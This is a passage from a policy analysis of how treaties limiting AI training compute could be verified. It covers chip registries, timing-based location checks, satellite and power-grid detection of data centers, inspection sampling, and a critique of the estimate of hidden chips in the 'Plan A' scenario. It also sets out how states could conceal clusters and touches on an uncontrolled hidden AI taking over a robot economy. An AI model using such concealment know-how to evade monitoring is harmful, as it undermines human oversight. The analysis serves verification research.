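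Chip supply is a tighter limit, because a holdout that can offer land and power still needs chips from the same few makers as everyone else. China is the only holdout likely to have a large alternative supply, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Developers have also been reluctant to train on Chinese chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, Grunewald and Fist found only two trained on Chinese hardware. If the parties controlled new sales, leakage would come mainly from smuggling and from chips already abroad, and it would shrink as those chips aged.

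Host governments have reasons both to welcome displaced compute and to refuse it. Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Much of that investment depends on Chinese demand. Yet CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that within about a week of the new rule, Malaysia was advising its data centers not to serve seven companies on an American blacklist, including Megaspeed.

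American pressure works on host countries because they want American chips. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Tan warns that such pressure could push data centers toward Chinese chips, though China has few to export for now. A holdout with its own leverage can also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in many weapons. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year.

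### Rules that follow the company

The most direct way to address renting is a rule that applies to a company wherever the chips it uses are located. The November rule applies to Chinese companies in this way. Under a treaty, each party could require its own companies to declare every large training run anywhere in the world, including runs on rented chips and runs by subsidiaries.

Such a rule would deter large, established companies, which have assets and staff at home that a government can penalise, but it would be much less effective against a new company set up abroad for one project. Companies could avoid a test based on headquarters alone by moving their headquarters, so a treaty would also need to consider who pays for a training run and who receives the finished model. The treaty could not bind a holdout's own developers.

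### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers can check who their customers are before renting them large clusters, much as banks check who owns an account. American rules already require some such checks. A January 2026 Federal Register rule on sales of certain chips to China requires buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The November rule requires overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users.

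Checking every customer would be expensive and mostly pointless. Tan suggests starting with known restricted companies and auditing other customers only when they exceed a compute threshold. If the threshold were set at the level of the November rule, it would cover customers renting about 760 H100s or more, who are few enough for a provider to investigate properly.

Customers can hide behind intermediaries, which makes customer checks less reliable. Providers also do not know what their customers rent from other providers, though a shared record of large rentals would help with this. The checks establish who is using the chips but not what they are computing. Providers generally say that they do not monitor their customers' work, although they have the technical means to do so. In a holdout state, the checks would depend on providers whose government had no interest in them.

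### Chip registries and location checks

Export controls could also supply a first version of the chip registry that a treaty would need. Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. In the Megaspeed case, the gap of about 50,000 chips was discovered only after someone compared the company's imports with what Nvidia had found at Megaspeed's sites. With a registry and regular audits, officials could make that comparison every few months, which could expose diversion. But a registry depends on honest reports between audits, and it would start with no records of the millions of chips that companies have already sold.

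Location checks could fill part of this gap. Grunewald and Fist want chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China, and they want BIS to make regular proof a condition of importing more. One method is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

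(300 × 10) / 2 = 1,500 kilometres away.

A server in Johor could therefore confirm that a chip was outside mainland China. A slow reply would prove nothing, since ordinary network delay looks the same as distance. The method also fails if someone can copy the key to another machine, so it depends on how well the chip protects the key.

The location check would help a monitoring regime because it would work between inspections, and if a chip stopped replying, auditors could start with its serial number and owner. It would not detect remote access, because a chip in Johor would pass whether its user was in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. The owner would still have to know and report who was renting the chip.

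## What can outsiders detect in a state that hosts no monitors?

Outsiders can usually find a very large data center in a holdout state, and they can estimate how many chips the country has bought. They will probably miss a site that draws less than about 10 megawatts. From a distance, they can learn very little about what any chip is computing. Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites, but the host government controls those records.

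### Whose consent each method needs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten detection methods by the permission they require. Remote sensing, informants, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence need little or no permission from the suspected state. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need that state's approval. Chips that report where they are or how they are used require the cooperation of the companies that make them.

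Koopmanschap and Barten later divided the methods more finely. They list aerial surveillance separately because a government can close its airspace, and they treat power monitoring as something that needs a utility's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues had counted it among the methods that need no consent, since spies might steal grid data. Combining the two schemes gives this list:

| Consent needed | Methods | Usable against a holdout? |
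|---|---|---|
| None | Satellites, trade and company records, financial intelligence, informants | Yes |
| Airspace access | Drones and crewed aircraft | Only if it allows the flights |
| Utility cooperation | Meter and grid data | Only through espionage |
| Entry to sites | Inspections, cameras | No |
| Chipmakers' agreement | Location checks and usage reports built into chips | Partly |

The last row is marked "partly" because chip-making states could require such features in any chips sold to a holdout. One precedent is Nvidia graphics cards with firmware that could detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But the chips already in circulation lack these features, and a holdout could take as long as it liked to disable them in new ones.

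### Power, heat and cooling

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a site that draws 10 megawatts must also get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat. The equipment for this usually stands outdoors or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it. Koopmanschap and Barten allow roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent and describe the cooling at three sizes. The last row extends their figures to a larger site:

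| H100-equivalents | Power and heat | Usual cooling | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre shipping container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Long rows of cooling units | A large campus, usually with its own substation |

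The important change for detection comes between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as other businesses, so a single chiller does not stand out. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small does stand out. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

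Detection depends on how much power a site draws, so more efficient chips let a state run more compute unnoticed. Ten megawatts would run nearly 5,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, and more than 11,000 at that of the Nusajaya site in Malaysia. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a state that could always buy the newest chips could double the compute it runs under 10 megawatts about every 18 months. Cutting off a holdout's supply of new chips would therefore also make its sites easier to find.

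### Searching by satellite

To find a data centre in satellite images, an analyst looks for a large hall with cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, most of the data centre features are visible at 50 centimetres per pixel, but seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires images finer than 30 centimetres per pixel.

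High-resolution satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, a complete set for Malaysia, which covers about 330,000 square kilometres, would cost about $5 million, and a set for China about $144 million. A government could afford either, though keeping them up to date would multiply the cost. Analysts can save money by first checking free, low-resolution images for newly cleared land.

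Most searches start with a tip. When Epoch AI learned that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for cleared land there and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A holdout state might publish no permits and allow no local press coverage, so the same effort would probably find less there than it did in the United States.

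Outsiders can estimate how much power a data center's AI equipment could draw even without monitors in the country. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public sources to estimate that such equipment at the Horinger campus in China could draw up to 286 megawatts. They learned from Huawei's own documents that the campus had servers designed for training and running large models. The images alone would have shown a large data center but left its purpose uncertain.

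Outsiders often cannot be sure whether a data center is used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-center electricity went to work other than AI, and they expect a state could easily disguise the differences in cooling between AI and other data centers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 data centers in China with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, or roughly 24 megawatts each. A satellite search of China would therefore find hundreds of ordinary data centers along with any AI sites. The article promotes a database that its publisher sells, and it notes that published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

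Measuring a site is easier than identifying its purpose, but outsiders still make mistakes. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. It once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building's size. One of Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, even though Amazon was not trying to hide anything. A lack of visible cooling is therefore weak evidence that a building holds no large cluster.

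Other instruments can show whether a site is operating. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes measurements of pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis. A NASA satellite recorded emissions rising as the site grew, to levels far above what the permit implied. But the method would work only for very large sites that burn fuel nearby. Colossus 2 was using nearly a gigawatt, and each pixel in the satellite data covered 2 by 4.5 kilometres. Monitors would also need a comparable satellite over the holdout, because the study relied on hourly coverage of the contiguous United States.

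Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, from the side as well as from above. Epoch AI uses thermal video from drones to tell when a data center has started running. But aerial images show only the outside of a building, and the holdouts most likely to build large secret sites are also likely to refuse overflights.

### How firm is the 10-megawatt limit?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much less reliable below that size. Their ratings of three methods, again assuming no concealment, are:

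| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Works partly | Fails |
| Power records | Works | Works partly | Works partly | Fails |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is a single open test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built software that judges whether a satellite image shows a data center. In the test set, it recognised every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

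Four misses are too few to show that small sites can't be detected. Software that recognised half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The test also leaves a gap between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, where the real limit might lie. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not establish the smallest site a more determined search could find. Intelligence agencies may already be better at detecting small sites.

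In a real search, the false alarm rate matters as much as the miss rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200,000 buildings of a plausible size and the software wrongly flags 1% of them. Analysts would then have to check 2,000 false alarms. They could compare newer images and company records, but they could not send anyone to look inside buildings in a holdout state.

Deliberate concealment is a more serious problem, because test sets consist of data centers that somebody has already found. If a site is deliberately hidden, Koopmanschap and Barten expect all three methods in the table to fail at 10,000 H100-equivalents and to work only partly at 100,000. They think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide but cannot rule out that a state could do it. Baker and colleagues similarly expect satellites, open sources and even inspections to have difficulty detecting a well-hidden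 site with strict internal security. These are expert judgements, because nobody has published a test against a government that was actively hiding a data center.

Developers can weaken the size limit further by spreading one training run over several smaller sites, though they lose some efficiency. Ten sites of 5,000 chips could do much of the work of one site of 50,000, while drawing only about 6 megawatts each. The 10-megawatt figure therefore describes the smallest building that outsiders can reliably find, and a holdout's largest possible secret run could be considerably bigger.

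### Trade records, money and informants

Scher and Thiergart advise monitors to focus on chips because buildings are hard to find. They think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, but it would first have to obtain them. Fewer than 20 factories can make advanced AI chips, while hundreds or thousands of data centers could house them.

Customs data provide another check on the chipmakers' sales records. A sudden rise in a country's chip imports, beyond what its known data centers could use, would suggest an undiscovered site. Baker and colleagues suggest also examining the records of companies that supply the specialised cooling and electrical equipment data centers need. Banks can flag unusually large purchases, as American banks already do with suspicious transactions.

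Outsiders can estimate how many chips a holdout is hiding by comparing its chip purchases with its visible sites, but the errors are large. Suppose a holdout has bought exactly 200,000 H100-equivalents and satellite analysts estimate that its known data centers hold 150,000. If that estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4, the known sites could hold anywhere from 107,000 to 210,000, leaving between zero and 93,000 hidden chips. Some errors would cancel out across many sites, but an analyst who misjudged the chip type would repeat the same error at each one. Global accounts are no more precise, since hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. The comparison also works best for a country that, unlike China, makes no AI chips of its own.

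Informants can reveal things that satellite images and customs records cannot show, such as what the chips are computing. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. In a 2016 case, three people shared $83 million after exposing misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. A coalition could offer similar rewards and a new home abroad to engineers in a holdout state.

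The offer would be less attractive than it was at Merrill Lynch. An employee who reports a bank to its regulator has legal protection, while an engineer who passes a holdout's secrets to foreigners may face prison. The holdout's government has also made no commitments, so the engineer would not be exposing a broken one. Small sites, where satellites are least effective, also have fewer potential informants because they employ fewer people.

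Electronic intelligence is of limited use because most of the traffic during training flows between chips inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the little that leaves is weak evidence of what the chips are doing. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are poorly suited to searching a country.

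Combining these methods helps most when they fail independently. If satellites had a 60% chance of finding a particular site and purchase records had an independent 50% chance, using both would give an 80% chance of finding it.

### Finding small sites through the power grid

Electricity records can reveal sites far below the satellite limit. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined whether a company could secretly train a model in the United States by spreading the chips over many small sites. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. Each chip and its share of the server use about one kilowatt. Cooling adds around 60%, so the site draws

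16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW.

An average American household draws 1.2 kilowatts, so the site uses as much electricity as about 20 homes. Parshall concludes that it could not plausibly run on a household meter.

That leaves about 21 million commercial and industrial meters. Federal survey data indicate that about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, and most of those use much less at night. A training site runs at nearly full power around the clock. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly constant load. Inspectors could reasonably visit every building with that pattern.

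Utilities already search for unusual power use. Sacramento's utility helped police look for indoor cannabis farms by giving them lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, which Parshall estimates took around 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The province's utility reported cutting the theft by more than 80% after it installed smart meters and compared the power it supplied with the power it billed. These cases show that utilities can find loads of the relevant size, but most involved theft or a household tariff. A utility would have no reason to investigate a training site that paid a commercial bill unless the law required it.

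The harder case is a site behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice it if it used less than a fifth of the host's electricity. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips on that basis, and electricity data alone cannot show which of them do. Inspectors would have to visit a random sample. The next table gives the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years:

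| Size of the secret run (FLOP) | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year if inspectors know the size of the sites | Visits a year if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Parshall considers the inspection burden in many scenarios similar to that of the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, which carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The burden is far lower for larger runs because they need more sites, and each site gives inspectors another chance to detect the run.

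These results assume perfect inspectors and a reliable first screen of the meter data. If a visit found a hidden site only half the time, the first figure in the table would double to about 48,000. Parshall's simplest screen, which looked for a lasting rise in monthly electricity use, missed enough sites to nearly double the number of visits for 16-chip sites. More frequent readings can sometimes detect the regular pulse of a training run, but the detector was set to allow about one false alarm per power line per day. Across the country's 200,000 local lines, that would produce about six million false alarms a month.

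The most important limit is political. Parshall restricts the findings to countries that can trust their own grid and meter data. The method would therefore help a party police its own companies, but a holdout will not give foreigners its electricity records, and they could not check the records if it did.

Outsiders would struggle to steal enough grid data to find a 16-chip site. A spy might obtain readings from a few major power lines, but such a site accounts for only about 0.1% of the load on a typical high-voltage line. Finding it would require continuous readings from thousands of local lines or millions of customers. Stolen grid data could more plausibly confirm a suspicion about one large site.

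One part of the analysis does apply to holdouts, the shortlist of industrial sites that could hide a large cluster. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and only about 50 American industrial sites, such as refineries, steel mills and chip factories, are large enough for that to be no more than a fifth of their load. Outsiders could use industrial directories and satellite images to draw up a comparable list for a holdout, then watch those plants closely. For a 16-chip site, the list would be too long to be useful.

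### How many sites to inspect

The visit counts above come from a simple sampling formula. Suppose that k hidden sites lie among N candidates, and inspectors visit n candidates chosen at random. Each hidden site escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^k. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that probability must equal 0.05, which gives

n ≈ N(1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

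With 10,000 candidates and 100 hidden sites, 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.9705, so n is 10,000 × 0.0295, or about 295. The result depends heavily on the number of hidden sites:

| Hidden sites among 10,000 | Visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 1,000 | 30 |

Random inspections can expose a large network but are poor at finding a single site. This is a problem for strict treaties, because smaller training runs need fewer sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which Parshall's figures start. A run of that size would need only about two 16-chip sites over two years, and finding one of them among 235,000 candidates would take about 91,000 visits a year.

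The 95% target is a choice. Parshall notes that a rational violator is deterred once

chance of being caught > gain / (gain + penalty),

where the gain is the value of finishing the run undetected. If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance of being caught is enough, and inspectors looking for 100 sites among 10,000 need only 69 visits. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, they need the full 95%. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from AI might accept even worse odds.

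The formula also assumes that the hidden sites are on the list of candidates and that inspectors can enter any site they choose, but in a holdout state they cannot enter any. Outsiders could still apply the formula to satellite images by counting each close look at a building as a visit. If a look revealed a hidden site only 5% of the time, they would need 295 / 0.05 = 5,900 images. But that calculation works only if each site's chance of being detected is independent of the others'. If the sites all used the same design with no visible signs, analysts who missed one would probably miss the rest, however many images they bought.

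## How much unmonitored compute could a regime tolerate?

Any compute-monitoring regime will miss some chips, because satellites cannot reliably find sites below about 10 megawatts and holdout states can refuse all inspections. How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. An agreement meant only to give early warning of a very large training run might still work with more than 100,000 hidden chips, but as few as 80 could be enough to break a strict cap on training. For a halt lasting decades, the gap would have to be small enough to remain tolerable as training methods improve.

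### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have checked whether ambiguous tremors were small earthquakes or secret nuclear tests.

Neither number followed from the science. Suppose seismometers recorded 100 doubtful tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one tremor was a secret test, inspectors would have a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. If ten were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 27% with three visits and 53% with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors.

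Neither government could calculate whether a 27% chance of exposure was enough. The answer depended on three questions that people could disagree about even when they agreed on every seismic reading: how much a few undetected tests would help the other side, how much exposure would hurt it, and how dangerous the arms race would be without a treaty.

The two governments never agreed on the number of visits and remained four apart. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor largely from outside the other's territory. The narrower ban left less doubt about compliance, but it allowed both countries to go on testing underground for more than 25 years. States negotiating over AI could make the same trade by raising the compute threshold until a prohibited run needs a site too large to hide.

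### How long a hidden run takes

The time a training run needs is

training time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 of them do 4 × 10^18 and reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. Other combinations follow in proportion:

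| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months |

These times could be too long or too short. With 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours instead of three days. A hidden project that spread its chips over several sites would lose some of that speed. It would also need chips for experiments and failed runs, which the formula leaves out.

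Nobody would start an eight-year training run, because a developer who waited for better methods could overtake it. Scher and colleagues cite a roughly threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability. Suppose a developer has a fixed deadline and cannot change its methods once a run has begun. Waiting improves the methods but shortens the run, and the best trade-off is a run of 1 / ln 3 ≈ 0.91 years, or about 11 months. Slower research makes longer runs more attractive. If a treaty slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the best length would rise to about two and a half years.

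### From a threshold to a number of chips

A training run is unlikely to last more than a year, and in that time each H100 contributes about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP. Dividing a compute threshold by that amount gives the number of hidden chips that could reach it. Two of the thresholds below come from proposed bans. The other two come from laws that impose duties on developers without banning anything, but they show how much compute legislators have considered enough to regulate.

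| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it comes from | H100s needed to reach it in a year | In three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 79 | 320 |
| 10^25 | The EU's AI Act, which presumes "systemic risk" above it | 790 | 3,200 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53, which covers models above it | 7,900 | 32,000 |
| 10^27 | The more permissive proposed bans | 79,000 | 320,000 |

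Lowering a cap on training compute from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP shrinks the tolerable gap by a factor of a thousand. Satellites can usually find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding it, so outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing a single site that could break the higher cap within a year. They have almost no chance of noticing the 79 chips that could break the lower one in the same time. Enforcing the lower cap therefore depends on inspectors and on each government policing its own territory, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues want owners to register any cluster above 16 H100s.

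The chip counts in the table are limits on what any one developer can bring together, including chips at separate sites linked by a network, so who controls the chips matters as well as the total. Five thousand hobbyists with 16 H100s each would hold 80,000, but they could not easily train one model together, and most would not want to. One ministry with the same number could exceed the most permissive cap.

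### Time to react

An early-warning agreement can succeed without stopping a run, as long as other governments learn of the run in time to respond. If monitors need three months to notice a hidden run and governments need another three to respond, the agreement works only if the run takes at least six months. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, it could therefore tolerate up to about 160,000 hidden H100s, twice as many as a cap that assumes a one-year run.

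Open holdouts are much less of a problem for this aim. If sales records show that a country outside the agreement has 100,000 H100s, its neighbours can work out that it would need about nine and a half months to reach 10^27 FLOP. They can plan for that without knowing what the chips are doing today. Hidden chips do more harm because they shorten the time a country actually needs without changing anyone's estimate of it.

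The three months allowed for a response may be optimistic. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a plan for a US–China agreement, compares AI monitoring with radar stations that watch for nuclear missiles. Each side knows the other would see a launch, but signs of dangerous AI progress would be much less clear, and governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. If the argument lasted nine months instead of three, the tolerable stock would fall from 160,000 H100s to 79,000, even with the same monitoring.

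### Share or absolute number

People usually describe gaps in coverage as percentages, but even a small percentage can leave a lot of compute unmonitored, and the amount grows with the world's stock of chips. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a regime that located 98.5% of them would have missed 300,000, enough to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in just over three months. The stock has since grown to roughly 32 million, of which 1.5% is 480,000. If it reached 200 million, the same 1.5% would be three million chips, which could finish that run in ten days.

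The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limits in absolute numbers of chips and FLOP because what a hidden cluster can train depends on its own chips and methods, not on how many chips others own. If a run of a certain size could produce an AI system that nobody can control, it would be dangerous even if it used only one in a thousand of the world's chips. The draft also stops monitored developers from advancing, so they would have no stronger, supervised system to help contain the hidden one.

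Setting the limit on unmonitored compute as a share makes more sense if the monitored developers keep working, because the main danger is then that a hidden project overtakes them, and its chances depend on how its resources compare with theirs. Developers would keep working under Plan A, a US–China agreement proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in July 2026. When a critic suggested destroying advanced chip factories, the AI Futures Project replied that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a good deal during a long halt. Over ten years, it could make its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient while other developers made no progress.

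Percentages also suit agreements that only try to slow companies down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute between research and other work. In their example, research into new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without an agreement and 20% with one. They argue that strict auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the real share for this research might be as high as 26%, still far below 66%.

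The same 6% error would defeat a cap on training. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 6% of that is roughly 100,000, enough to complete a secret training run of 10^27 FLOP in nine and a half months.

### Plan A's missing 1.5%

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build superhuman AI ends badly. *AI 2040* describes what the group would like to happen instead. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends the deal but says it is not its best guess about the future. It does intend its description of the deal's effects as a prediction.

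The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both could audit. Developers would then keep improving their models under supervision until about 2035, when AI would match the best human experts. They would pause there for several years to work on safety.

The plan's best-known number is an estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports it in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Later in the post, he applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone, and then describes the other 1.5% as the share of its own compute that China might have hidden. China now holds roughly a tenth of the world's chips, so 1.5% of its stock would be about 0.15% of the world's, rather than 1.5%.

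The 1.5% is best read as a share of the world's compute, judging by a passage quoted from the scenario's supplement on covert projects. The estimate there is for a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins one year before the deal, while the United States makes a competent effort to prevent it. China could obtain an estimated 0.1% to 1.4% of "the world's AI-relevant compute" (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% is just above the top of that range.

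The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. That is ten times the stock at the end of 2025 and would require it to roughly double every year. The different readings then give:

| Reading | Hidden H100-equivalents in 2029 |
|---|---|
| 1.5% of the world's compute | 3 million |
| 1.5% of China's compute, if China has a tenth of the world's | 300,000 |
| The supplement's range, 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
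| The supplement's median, before allowing for detection | 1.5 million |
| The scenario's story of a Chinese covert project | 500,000 |

The blog post's reading is wrong and too reassuring. If China held a tenth of the world's compute and hid 1.4% of the world total, that would be 14% of its own chips. American inspectors would then have located 86% of China's stock, not 98.5%.

Experience with export controls suggests that even the top of the range may be too low. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 3.3% of the world's stock at the time. The low end of its range, 290,000, is 1.4%. Smugglers had several years to bring those chips in and faced very few enforcement officers, while Plan A assumes one year and a capable American government. Many of the smuggled chips may also be in ordinary data centers, where inspectors could find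 them once China agreed to inspections. But a state that expected a deal could start diverting chips more than a year ahead.

Rodriguez and Cox give a similar-sounding figure in a summary of a podcast about the plan. They write that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare. This figure describes where chips are when nobody has a reason to hide them. It is useful for estimating how many buildings inspectors would have to visit, but much less useful for estimating how many chips a government could hide if it tried.

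### Why the hidden project is slow in the scenario

Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that a hidden project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The training-time formula gives shorter times. A commenter on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* recalls that the fictional company in *AI 2027* used 4 × 10^28 FLOP to produce a superhuman system. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100s would need a little over six years for that, and 1.5 million would need about two.

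The difference comes from research. The formula gives the time for a training run whose recipe the developer already knows, but a hidden project would first have to find the recipe through thousands of experiments, which also need chips. Half of the scenario's 200 million chips are used for AI research before the deal. The hidden project has 500,000 chips, or 0.5% of the number used for that research.

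One reader worked out that the covert project in the scenario reaches the level of top human experts around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044, and asked why it should take more than ten years to do what the open race would have done in one. If the pace of research were proportional to compute, the project would take 200 years. A delay of about 14 years would fit a pace that rises with the square root of compute, since √200 ≈ 14. This is a rough reconstruction, because the group's model also includes methods that leak to the project from outside.

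Under the same rough rule, the time needed depends heavily on the number of chips. With the supplement's median of 1.5 million chips, the hidden project would have one sixty-seventh of the earlier research compute and would need about eight years. If the deal took full effect in 2030, the project would finish before 2040.

Plan A relies on more than a shortage of chips to hold back a secret AI project. In a reply to a critic that appears with *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the scenario's team gives three other obstacles. The project would struggle to stay secret for so long. It could not easily use the legal expert-level AI systems for its own research, because monitors would watch how people use them. And it would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that leading developers had before the deal. The team estimates that such a project has around a 10% chance of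 reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and that the deal itself has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then.

### How firm is the estimate?

The group does not treat these numbers as settled. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), posted the day after the scenario appeared, lists covert projects among the areas that most need research. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remain very uncertain.

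*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the proposal, identifies the same weakness. The case against covert projects rests on "plausible, but uncertain guesses" about how much compute one would need. There is some evidence, such as smuggling cases and sales records, for how many chips a state could hide, but no comparable evidence for how many it would need, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

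A new kind of AI could make the required number much smaller. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and several critics worry that a hidden team might find a design that learns as efficiently. The scenario's team replies that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and that large improvements that work with little compute have been rare. That argument is reasonable for any one year but weaker over 15 years, especially if AI speeds up neuroscience.

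Other critics think hidden projects are less of a threat than the AI Futures Project does. One puts the chance that spies would uncover a hidden project during a serious halt at more than 70% and expects other states to bomb it. The same critic points out that a hidden AI system would still have to act in the world. Building robots, weapons or chip factories would be conspicuous if nobody else was building them. Under Plan A, the hidden system could try to take over a large existing robot economy. A number of hidden chips that is tolerable during a halt might therefore be too high under Plan A, for reasons unrelated to training.

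Chips also wear out, perhaps after about five years of heavy use, so a hidden project that could not replace them would eventually run out. But in five years, 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the most permissive cap. Wear therefore helps sustain a halt that lasts for decades, provided that monitors control new chips, but does little to protect a training cap in its first few years.

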